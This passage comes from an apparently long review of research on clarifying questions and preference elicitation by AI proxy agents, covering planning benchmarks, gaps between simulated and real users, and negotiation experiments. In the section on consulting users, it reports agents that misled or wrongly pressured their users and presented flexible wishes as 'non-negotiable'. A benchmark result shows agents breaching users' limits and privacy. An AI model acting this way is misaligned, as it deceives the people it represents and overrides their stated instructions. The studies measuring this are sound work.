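*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with asking whatever would most reduce the agent's uncertainty, as the weaker agents in Baarslag and Kaisers' tests did. On ambiguous factual questions, the agents that asked to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as good, but with GPT-5.4 mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

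Their agent, REVOIR, also considers whether the user could correct a wrong answer. If corrections take little effort, acting first may bring out the same information as a question, and it spares users an unnecessary question when the agent has already understood their request. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in a test with a small Llama model, the total number of questions and corrections fell for REVOIR but rose for every other method. Giving a model more time to reason didn't have this effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

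### A test with facts that make no difference

In Ask2Decide, an agent plans tasks such as deliveries, staff rosters or production for an operator, who is a person or a program simulating one. The agent receives a short request and records that are incomplete or out of date. The operator knows what has changed today. Before submitting a plan, the agent can question the operator and run a solver, a program that computes the best plan for a stated problem. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

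Tang and colleagues use their own solver to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. They give every plan a loss from 0 to 1. The best plan has a loss of 0, a plan that costs 20% more than the best has a loss of 0.2, and an infeasible plan, such as one that uses a closed road, has a loss of 1. An agent that doesn't know whether a fact holds must still commit to one plan, and the regret of not knowing is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

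regret = the minimum, over all plans, of the larger of two losses: the plan's loss if the fact holds and its loss if it doesn't.

The regret is zero when the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on how likely the fact is. It can therefore be used to find facts that could matter, but it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a question is worth the operator's time.

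A change in a fact can reduce profit a lot and still have a regret of zero. In one task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for a sweet factory after the prices of glucose syrup and maltose have both changed. The highest possible profit is now $2,800. It would have been $3,250 at the old price of glucose syrup, but the same blend is best at either price. The factory loses the $450 whether or not the agent asks about glucose syrup, so asking has no value. At the old price of maltose, the highest profit would have been $5,110, with a different blend. The regret for maltose is 0.093, because an agent that doesn't know its price risks falling at least 9.3% short of the best result.

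Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, although the records give 11:40. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second, so an agent that judged each question by itself would never ask about it.

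Many of the facts that matter have a twin, a fact of the same form about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's early return is the fact that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds of fact at the same rate, while one that thinks about its plan should learn more of the facts that matter.

The 43 tasks contain 131 facts that matter and 95 twins. Tang and colleagues ran each model on every task twice, once with a simulated operator and once with all the facts given at the start.

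| Model | Questions per task | Initial plans infeasible | Loss of initial plan | Loss with all facts given | Facts that matter, learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

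When the agents were given all the facts, 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask. The models could therefore use most of the facts once they had them, and produced far more infeasible plans because they didn't find them out. Their preference for the facts that matter was weak, and may be weaker than it looks, since each figure comes from a single run per task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals overlap, at 42% to 63% for facts that matter and 30% to 53% for twins.

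The operator in the test answers only questions about specific objects, because otherwise "Any other constraints?" would reveal every hidden fact at once. This rule makes asking harder than it needs to be. A real dispatcher might well answer that question usefully, and in Huang and colleagues' auctions a single open question was the best way to start. Fewer plans may therefore fail in practice than in the test. The rule shouldn't affect the comparison with the twins, which are just as hard to ask about.

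### Why more questions need not improve the plan

On 17 larger tasks, with many named flights, ships or clients, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on any of the smaller tasks. It learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. Its initial plans had an average loss of 0.88, compared with 0.07 when it was given all the facts.

Questions about twins can't help, and they use up the operator's 15 messages. Even questions about the right facts may help little, because one missing fact can make a plan infeasible. A task has on average three facts that matter. If an agent needs all three and has an even chance of finding each, it will find all three only one time in eight. Finding two may leave it with the same loss as finding none. Similarly, in Parkes' example with the narrow price range, the first question was worth much less than the second.

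Even when every answer helps, the person's effort eventually outweighs the gain. In Dong and colleagues' animal and medical games, where each question carried a penalty of 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 4.75 with five questions, 8.30 with ten, 7.50 with fifteen and 6.00 with twenty. The agent could ask at most ten questions per diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of one to three questions and found that how often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking.

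An agent can also learn what it failed to ask when its plan is rejected. After up to two revisions, the average loss of the three models that asked regularly fell to between 0.42 and 0.45, although their initial plans had differed widely. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 while it asked almost no questions. Tang and colleagues therefore judge an agent's questions by its initial plan. But checking and rejecting a plan also takes effort from the operator, and it works only if nobody has yet acted on the plan. Learning this way suits an agent that schedules meetings better than one that sends out lorries.

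### How simulated users distort the results

To see how people answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. The default simulator, a language model with a simple prompt, omitted it in only 7% of its replies. People often just said the plan was wrong or gave a hint.

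This difference made the agent look worse at asking questions with the default simulator than with people, but slightly better at recovering from infeasible plans. With the default simulator, 48.5% of initial plans were infeasible, compared with 32.9% with people. After revisions, 6.1% were infeasible with the simulator and 7.6% with people.

Tang and colleagues then built a simulator that copies their participants' habits. A program randomly chooses whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, and how long the reply should be, at the rates they observed. A language model then picks the facts and writes the reply. This simulator omitted the correcting fact in 48% of replies, and on eleven measures of style and content it was about twice as close to people as the default. Its effect on the plans is less clear, as agents ended with an optimal plan in 77% of cases with the new simulator, 82%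 with people and 83% with the default. The participants were role-players working from written notes, and an experienced dispatcher might explain a rejection more fully or less fully than they did.

Two larger studies used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes bookings or handles returns. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were more polite, complained less when something went wrong and gave more details at the start. A real customer might open with "I need help with a return", while a simulated one would add a full name, an email address and an order number, leaving the agent less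 to ask about. A prompt based on these findings made one simulator more lifelike in some ways but less lifelike overall.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulated customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks of varying difficulty. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the gap between simulated and human results would happen by chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the simulated results.

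The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The simulated results differed from the true success rate by an average of 20.3 percentage points for African American Vernacular English speakers, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. An agent tuned on simulated customers might therefore ask too few questions of the people it understands least.

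### Training agents to ask better

Prompting a model to ask when necessary has little effect on whether it asks at the right time. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* with questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" for a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A model prompted to choose between asking and answering asked more often when the question was clear than when it was ambiguous. In one case it asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated its original question, and the model gave a wrong total.

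CIGAsk uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a score for each. It adds two rewards to the score for a correct answer. The first is for useful questions. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the reward grows with the increase in likelihood. The second is for asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one, and gets zero for not asking about a clear one.

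The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Trained on sample conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, neither extra reward | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Reward for useful questions only | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
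| Reward for timing only | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| Both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The trained model replied to the example with "Which period are you asking about?" and got the right figure. But only 16% of the queries in this collection are ambiguous, so for every 100 queries the model would ask roughly 14 useful questions and 22 unnecessary ones. A person might find that tiresome, given that Zhang and colleagues' annotators objected most to questions the agent could have avoided.

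*SpeakRL* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, with a second language model grading the questions. It reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's, with shorter conversations. CollabLLM, one of several related methods listed in *AcCoRD* (2026), rewards a model for how its replies affect later turns of the conversation.

Untrained agents can sometimes do better than trained ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR, which needs no training, on simulated cooking tasks where the user had preferences they hadn't stated, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's unstated preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without these examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many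 questions.

Zhang and colleagues also improved the questions without training. Before a question reaches the user, a second call to the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said and the agent has looked up, then approves, improves or blocks it. Under the same limit on questions, this cut the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% and lowered the task score by less than one point out of 100. Without the record, the check lowered both the score and the quality of the questions, while the demand on the user's attention stayed the same. The agent probably needs the record because an earlier answer may have dropped out of the recent conversation, in which case the model can't detect a repeated question.

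These gains all come from simulated users. Li and colleagues trained their model with a simulated user that had exact preferences and always cooperated, so the model was trained on conversations in which a well-chosen question brings out the missing fact. Like Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, they leave for future work whether their agents ask questions as well when a person gives a vague answer.

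## How well are real people represented after a few choices or a short interview?

A proxy agent predicts a person's choices modestly better after seeing a few earlier choices or a short instruction. In the most direct test with real people, an agent that knew nothing about a person matched 65% of that person's decisions, and one that had seen thirteen earlier choices matched 74%. In another trial, agents traded real goods after interviews of less than ten minutes. Most participants were satisfied, but the trial doesn't show what a longer interview would have added.

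### Choices compared with written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways for people to tell an agent about their attitude to risk, in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States.

1. Each person chose between two lotteries, 13 times.
2. With those choices still in view, they wrote an instruction in their own words for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it.
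3. They decided whether an agent should act on their choices or on their instruction.
4. They made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with an agent's predictions.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then predicted the new choices, once from the earlier choices and once from the instruction. Each person's bonus was determined by a randomly drawn decision, either their own or an agent's, so people had reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions, since a chatbot might have written it.

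| What the agent knew about the person | New choices matched | Gain over knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | none |
| Two easy choices | 68% | 3 points |
| Two harder choices | about 71% | about 6 points |
| The person's written instruction | 71% | 6 points |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% | 8 points |
| All 13 choices | 74% | 9 points |

Each lottery choice is a comparison query, and two well-chosen queries produced about two thirds of the gain from thirteen. Easy queries helped less because nearly everyone answers them the same way. In some, one lottery was better in every respect, so the agent could have predicted the answer without asking.

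The three-point lead of the choices over the instruction is statistically clear but small, less than half a decision in thirteen. The gap may be larger in ordinary use, because these people had just made 13 choices and could look back at them while writing, whereas someone instructing a shopping agent usually has no such choices to consult. Ellis and Huang count choices but don't compare how long it takes to make two choices with how long it takes to write an instruction.

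The agent given the choices matched 99% of the easy decisions and about 70% of the others, many of which were between lotteries with similar average payments. As with Ann and Ben's single item, mistakes are most common when they lose the person the least money, so a match rate of 74% doesn't mean that the person loses 26% of the value. Ellis and Huang don't calculate the actual loss.

A better model might not do much better with the same 13 answers. A standard economic formula, fitted to each person's choices, matched 75% of their new choices, which is statistically the same as Claude's result. None of the new questions exactly repeated an earlier one, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches come from people who would answer the same question differently another time.

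### Why the instructions were less useful

Written instructions can convey nearly everything the agent learned from the choices. When Claude wrote instructions using the same information and directions as the participants, the agent that followed them did about as well as the agent given the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in people's instructions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's. An instruction such as "pick the highest chance of winning" leaves out how much average payment the person would give up for a better chance. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

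Ellis and Huang also found that the two agents' match rates were closer when a person's text resembled Claude's. This evidence is weaker, because similarity explains only about 1% of the variation in the gap. The fitted line also implies that even a text identical in meaning would only halve the gap, from 16 points to 8.

Having a model write the instruction helps only if the model writes it well. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results held, but GPT-5.4's own instructions did no better than people's. GPT-5.4 matched 74% when it was given instructions written by Claude.

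Claude's prediction from the choices differed from its prediction from the instruction in 25% of cases. When given both, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of those cases, while GPT-5.4 followed it in 49% of the cases where its own two predictions differed. The overall match rates imply that the prediction from the choices was right in about 56% of Claude's conflicts, so Claude's preference for the instruction probably made it somewhat less accurate.

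### People for whom choices work better

Predictions based on the choices were more accurate for 46% of people, those based on the instruction were more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. With thirteen predictions per person, one prediction changes accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, so some of these differences must be luck. But the results also differed systematically between people whose choices fit the standard theory of risk and people whose choices didn't.

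Many people who prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40 also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. This reversal violates expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value of each prize by its probability, because the second choice only divides both chances by four. Ellis and Huang's first 13 questions included four tests for reversals of this general kind. A quarter of people showed none, and 23% showed three or four.

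Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent given the instruction and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. The instruction "take the safe option" fits the first choice in the example but not the second. To describe both choices, the person would have to notice the reversal and explain when it applies.

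People were poor judges of which method served them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but those who picked the instruction-based agent expected it to do better when on average it did worse, and those who picked the choice-based agent greatly overestimated the difference. Asking people whether they would rather describe or demonstrate their preferences is therefore not a reliable way to choose a method. An agent that has seen some of a person's choices can instead check whether an instruction would have predicted them.

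### Reporting values for university courses

People also make mistakes when an agent asks them for numbers. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested an early version of the course allocation form that Soumalias and colleagues later simulated. In 2011, 132 Wharton business students had ten minutes to fill in the form for 25 real courses. A program then gave everyone nearly the same budget of artificial money, found prices that roughly balanced supply and demand, and bought each student the best schedule they could afford according to their form. The program was in effect a proxy agent, and the instructions compared it to someone shopping on the student's behalf.

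Nobody knows the students' true preferences, so Budish and Kessler showed each student up to 19 pairs of schedules, asked which one in each pair they preferred, and treated the answers as the truth. This assumes that comparing two schedules is much easier than filling in the form. The students may also have answered less carefully than in a real allocation, because they would not receive either schedule.

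By this standard, students preferred the schedules the program bought for them to those they got by bidding in Wharton's existing auction, but their mistakes on the form considerably reduced this advantage. They had more trouble saying how much they liked a course than ranking courses. This supports the assumption behind Amanatidis and colleagues' methods that rankings take less effort to obtain than values.

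Wharton adopted the system in 2013. The share of students who called course allocation effective rose from 24% in the old auction's last year to 53% in the new system's first, although this reflects all the rule changes, not just the form. Students' rough reports were good enough to improve on the old auction, but more accurate reports would have improved results further.

### A market after ten-minute interviews

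Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put proxy agents into a market for real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each interview took less than ten minutes. Each person's answers went into the instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and could not consult the people they represented or ask them to approve a deal.

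Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people and interviews. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

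| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is even | 4.05 against 4.06 |

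The median price was $12, so these differences are large. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Both models worked from the same interview, so Haiku's lower price wasn't the result of asking fewer questions.

Participants hardly noticed whether Opus or Haiku represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. They also couldn't see the deals that a better-informed agent might have found.

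Satisfaction may partly reflect the effort people saved. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites studies in which users preferred agents that performed worse but required less thought. That preference may be reasonable if avoiding the effort of answering questions is worth more to users than the value they lose.

Whether participants asked for a friendly or an aggressive agent had no detectable effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents paid $0.56 more on average, but the reported p-value implies a 95% range from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so the trial can't rule out a saving as large as the one from using Opus. The evidence about the models is stronger because Anthropic assigned them at random, while participants chose their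 own bargaining style.

### What the interviews missed

One agent bought its user the exact snowboard they already owned. It had judged their taste well but didn't know what they owned, and a second identical snowboard is worth much less than the first. An item's value depends on what the person already has, just as the stylus's value depended on the tablet.

The question "Do you already own one?" would have prevented this purchase. An interviewer would have had little reason to ask it about snowboards before anyone had listed one, since it applies equally to hundreds of other things. The question became obvious once the agent was about to buy, but the rules didn't let it ask questions at that point. In this case, one question just before the purchase would probably have been more useful than another minute of interview.

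The trial can't show how asking more questions would generally have changed the outcomes, because Anthropic didn't vary the length of the interviews. Everyone had one short interview, which was used in all four markets. A two-minute interview might have worked as well, and a half-hour one might have worked much better. Comparing people whose interviews happened to be longer with the rest wouldn't settle this, because people with more to trade probably talk for longer. A proper test could use the parallel markets, giving agents in one market the full interview and agents in another only its first three minutes.

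There is also no figure for efficiency. Anthropic knew the asking prices and the lowest prices that sellers would accept. But unlike researchers with simulated bidders, it didn't know what every item was worth to every possible buyer, so the 186 deals could be most of the worthwhile trades or a small part of them.

### The same goal, but different instructions

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), found that instructions had a large effect on bargaining even when everyone had the same goal. Participants wrote one strategy for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling one. The buyer could instead pay a dealer $22,000, and the seller could trade the car in for $18,000, so each deal divided $4,000. Participants earned a larger bonus the more of this amount their agents won. They could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they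 liked.

The experiment gave everyone the same goal, so the agents had no preferences to discover. Any differences between people's results therefore came from the wording of their instructions or the randomness of the language model. According to Imas's slides, differences in the text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in outcomes, and measured traits of the people who wrote them, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17%. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas, reports that 73% of the variation was predictable from who the people were.

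When people bargained with each other directly, they most often split the money evenly. When agents bargained instead, the results varied at least as much. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and warn that it may become a new source of inequality. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, too, the gap between choices and instructions was smaller for people who were comfortable with AI.

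Anthropic notes that these results are in some tension with its own. One likely reason is that participants in Project Deal answered an interviewer's questions, whereas Imas and colleagues' participants wrote the whole strategy themselves. A standard interview may help people who would write poor instructions, though neither study tested this. Anthropic also compared only aggressive instructions with the rest, which misses most of the ways two strategies can differ. The studies also disagree about models. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, while Project Deal compared a company's strongest model with its smallest.

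*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents that were positive, expressed gratitude and asked questions reached more deals and got better results. Longer conversations more often ended without a deal. These are associations, so they don't show that telling an agent to be friendly would improve its results.

### When the agent already knows enough

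An agent that knows exactly what its user wants can still bargain badly, and asking the user more questions won't help. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, warranty and delivery. Each agent knew its own side's preferences, and in some negotiations it also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The table shows each side's results on a scale from 0 (as good as walking away) to 1 (the best possible contract for that side).

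| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's utility fell, possibly by chance, and there was no sign of the expected gain. The agents had understood the information, since their written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. They then made concessions on those priorities without demanding enough in return. For example, when sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, they got almost the same price as when buyers gave up theirs.

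The final price depended far more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making the agents write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in return. When both sides were informed, this brought deals no closer to an efficient trade, and 20% of negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 13% without the written plan. They suggest that agents should search through possible series of offers, as Baarslag and Kaisers' agent did. The experiments used two open models from 2025, so newer models may bargain better.

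In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave nine models the formulas for their payoffs and had them negotiate a quantity of goods and a payment. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. When delay reduced the value of a deal, the extra rounds eliminated 21% to 34% of the total available gain.

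The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. An automatic profit check would catch these mistakes without taking any of the user's time. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's average share of the gains also varied by developer, from 40% with OpenAI's models to 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

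Of the factors Liang and Xu varied, the patience they announced for each side had by far the largest effect on how the gains were divided. A firm can choose what level of patience to announce regardless of its real cost of waiting. So even after asking its user how urgent a deal is, an agent would still have to decide how urgent to make it look.

In consumer sales, the loss from a weak agent can be smaller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. An agent can also get an acceptable price while breaching its duties. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect users' limits and private information, 48% of agreements breached one of the agent's duties. The share of negotiations that succeeded without such a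 breach ranged from 6% to 75% across models.

### Consulting the user after the first interview

Project Deal can't show what later contact with the user would have added, but the October 2026 study by Pan and colleagues gives some idea. Across all eight models, earnings rose about half as much when a simulated user spoke only at the start as when the user took part throughout. In a smaller test with four models, the gains were 18.6% and 24.0% respectively, so an opening conversation may sometimes produce most of the gain.

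Learning preferences alone can't explain these gains, which depended heavily on the negotiation and the model. Having a user raised earnings by 35.8% in a simple haggle over one price but by only 1.4% in the sale of a used car. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7% on average, which is not statistically significant.

Agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed requirement in 17.4% of runs when they worked with a user, compared with 2.9% when they worked from a written description. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Exaggerating preferences in this way had little connection with better results.

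Letting the user read the whole negotiation did not help either. In the four-model test, agents misled or wrongly pressured users in 13.9% of runs when the user could see every message to the other side, and in 13.4% when the user could not. The users were language models, and a person who spotted a false report might object more strongly. But few people would use an agent if they had to read every message it sent.

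## What determines the cost of learning a person's preferences?

The number of answers a proxy agent needs depends on how many different preferences the person might have, how good the agent's prior is, how often the answers are wrong, how exact the decision must be, and how many later decisions can use the same answers. Information theory measures the first four in bits, and reusing the answers spreads the total over several decisions.

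### The arithmetic of answers

Suppose a person has one of 1,024 possible preference profiles, all equally likely, and the agent may ask any yes-or-no question about which one it is. A question that splits the profiles evenly leaves 512, a second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Each doubling of the number of profiles adds only one question, so a million profiles take twenty. (In Nisan and Segal's auctions, there are so many possible valuations that even the logarithm of their number grows exponentially with the number of items.)

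This assumes perfect answers. If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it carries at most

*I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

An answer that is right 80% of the time provides *I*(0.8), or about 0.28 bits, so ten bits take at least about 36 answers on average. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), dividing the bits needed by *I*(*p*) gives the average number of questions necessary and sufficient to make the chance of a final mistake negligible, at least when there are many possibilities. This number rises steeply as accuracy falls toward 50%. Ten bits take 19 answers if each is right 90% of the time, 84 at 70%, and 344 at 60%.

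An agent could deal with mistakes by repeating each of the ten questions and taking the majority answer. To get all ten right with 95% probability, it would have to ask each one 15 times, or 150 questions in all. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, analyse a better method, which gives every possibility a weight. After each answer, the agent multiplies the weights of the possibilities that agree with it by 0.8 and the others by 0.2, then chooses a question that splits the total weight as evenly as it can. For a network of options in which each answer points towards the target, they prove that the average number of questions is at most

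(bits in the prior + log₂(1/δ) + 1) / *I*(*p*),

where δ is the accepted chance of a final mistake. For 1,024 equally likely options and a 5% chance of a mistake, that is 55 questions.

An agent has to ask more questions to be more confident in its result. To find the highest price on a long list that someone would pay, it has to confirm both that the person would pay that price and that they would refuse the next one up. When answers are right 80% of the time, each tenfold cut in an already small chance of error adds about six questions to the minimum, according to the formula in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023).

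"Bits in the prior" means the prior's entropy, which is lower when some profiles are more likely than others. Suppose half of all people share one profile and the rest are spread evenly over the other 1,023. The agent first asks whether the person has the common profile, and half the time it can stop there. Otherwise it needs ten more questions, so the average is six. If the prior is wrong and nobody has the common profile, the average rises to eleven.

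The decision may not depend on the exact profile either. If the 1,024 profiles lead to only eight different best choices, with 128 profiles for each, the agent needs three bits.

| Situation | Perfect answers | Answers that are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| About a million equally likely profiles | 20 | 72 |
| 1,024 equally likely profiles | 10 | 36 |
| 1,024 profiles, one shared by half of all people | 6 | 22 |
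| 1,024 equally likely profiles, eight possible best choices | 3 | 11 |

Real agents will usually need more than this, because they can't always find a question that splits the possibilities evenly. Mistakes may also follow a pattern. Someone who misunderstands a contract term will give the same wrong answer every time.

### How the number of attributes matters

Agents often assume that utility is a weighted sum of attributes, such as the rent, size and location of a flat. The unknown is then a set of weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show how to find the weights with comparison queries when answers are perfect. The agent keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far. It takes one dimension of this set at a time and constructs two options whose comparison cuts the set roughly in half. For *m* attributes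 and a distance of at most ε between the estimated and true weights, the number of comparisons is, apart from a constant factor,

(*m* − 1) log₂(√(*m* − 1) / 2ε).

With ε at 0.05, this comes to about 17 comparisons for five attributes, 44 for ten and 103 for twenty. Doubling the number of attributes more than doubles the number of comparisons, while halving the permitted error for ten attributes adds only nine.

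The agent must be free to choose the comparisons. Ge and colleagues give an example in which one option in every pair is better on all attributes. Everyone chooses the better option, so the agent learns nothing about the weights, even from an unlimited number of perfect answers. An agent that only watches past purchases may be in this position. It can still learn to predict choices of the same kind as those it has seen, but halving its error rate takes about twice as many observations.

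Noise in people's answers means that an agent needs more questions to compare two options that are almost equally good, because each answer is little better than chance. Ge and colleagues have the agent repeat each question and count the answers. The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the answers' edge over chance, so answers that are right 55% of the time need 36 times as many repetitions as answers that are right 80% of the time. Noise can also be informative if its pattern is known. Someone who picks the larger flat nine times out of ten probably cares more about size than someone who picks it six times out of ten.

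When items have dozens of attributes, the agent can first find out which ones matter to the person. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025), each question shows a few real items described by only some of their attributes, and the person picks a favourite or says that none of these attributes matters. The second answer may remove several attributes at once. People have to imagine that the items are identical in every other respect, which is easier for laptops than for flats.

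### Methods for choosing the next question

An agent that expects to make many decisions it can't foresee should ask the questions that reveal the most about the person's preferences as a whole. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) surveys geometric versions of this idea, in which the preference weights that fit the answers so far form a solid shape and each question cuts it through the middle. One version tolerates a limited number of inconsistent answers, and another replaces the shape with a probability distribution. In simulations in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025), the agent learned as much from 15 questions chosen based on its uncertainty as from more than 40 random ones.

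For a single decision among known options, an agent with a reasonable prior does better to ask the question with the highest value of information, as Baarslag and Kaisers' negotiating agent did. It then doesn't ask about preferences that can't affect the choice.

An agent without a prior can limit the worst case instead, as Boutilier and colleagues' data-centre manager did by choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) gives the formal definitions:

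regret of option *d* = (utility of the best option) − (utility of *d*),

maximum regret of *d* = the largest regret of *d* under any utility function that fits the answers.

Suppose an agent is choosing among three flats, each scored from 0 to 1 on cheapness and on location. The weight on cheapness, *w*, could be anything from 0 to 1, and the weight on location is 1 − *w*.

| Flat | Cheapness | Location | Utility | Maximum regret before any question |
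|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7*w* | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8*w* | 0.8 |

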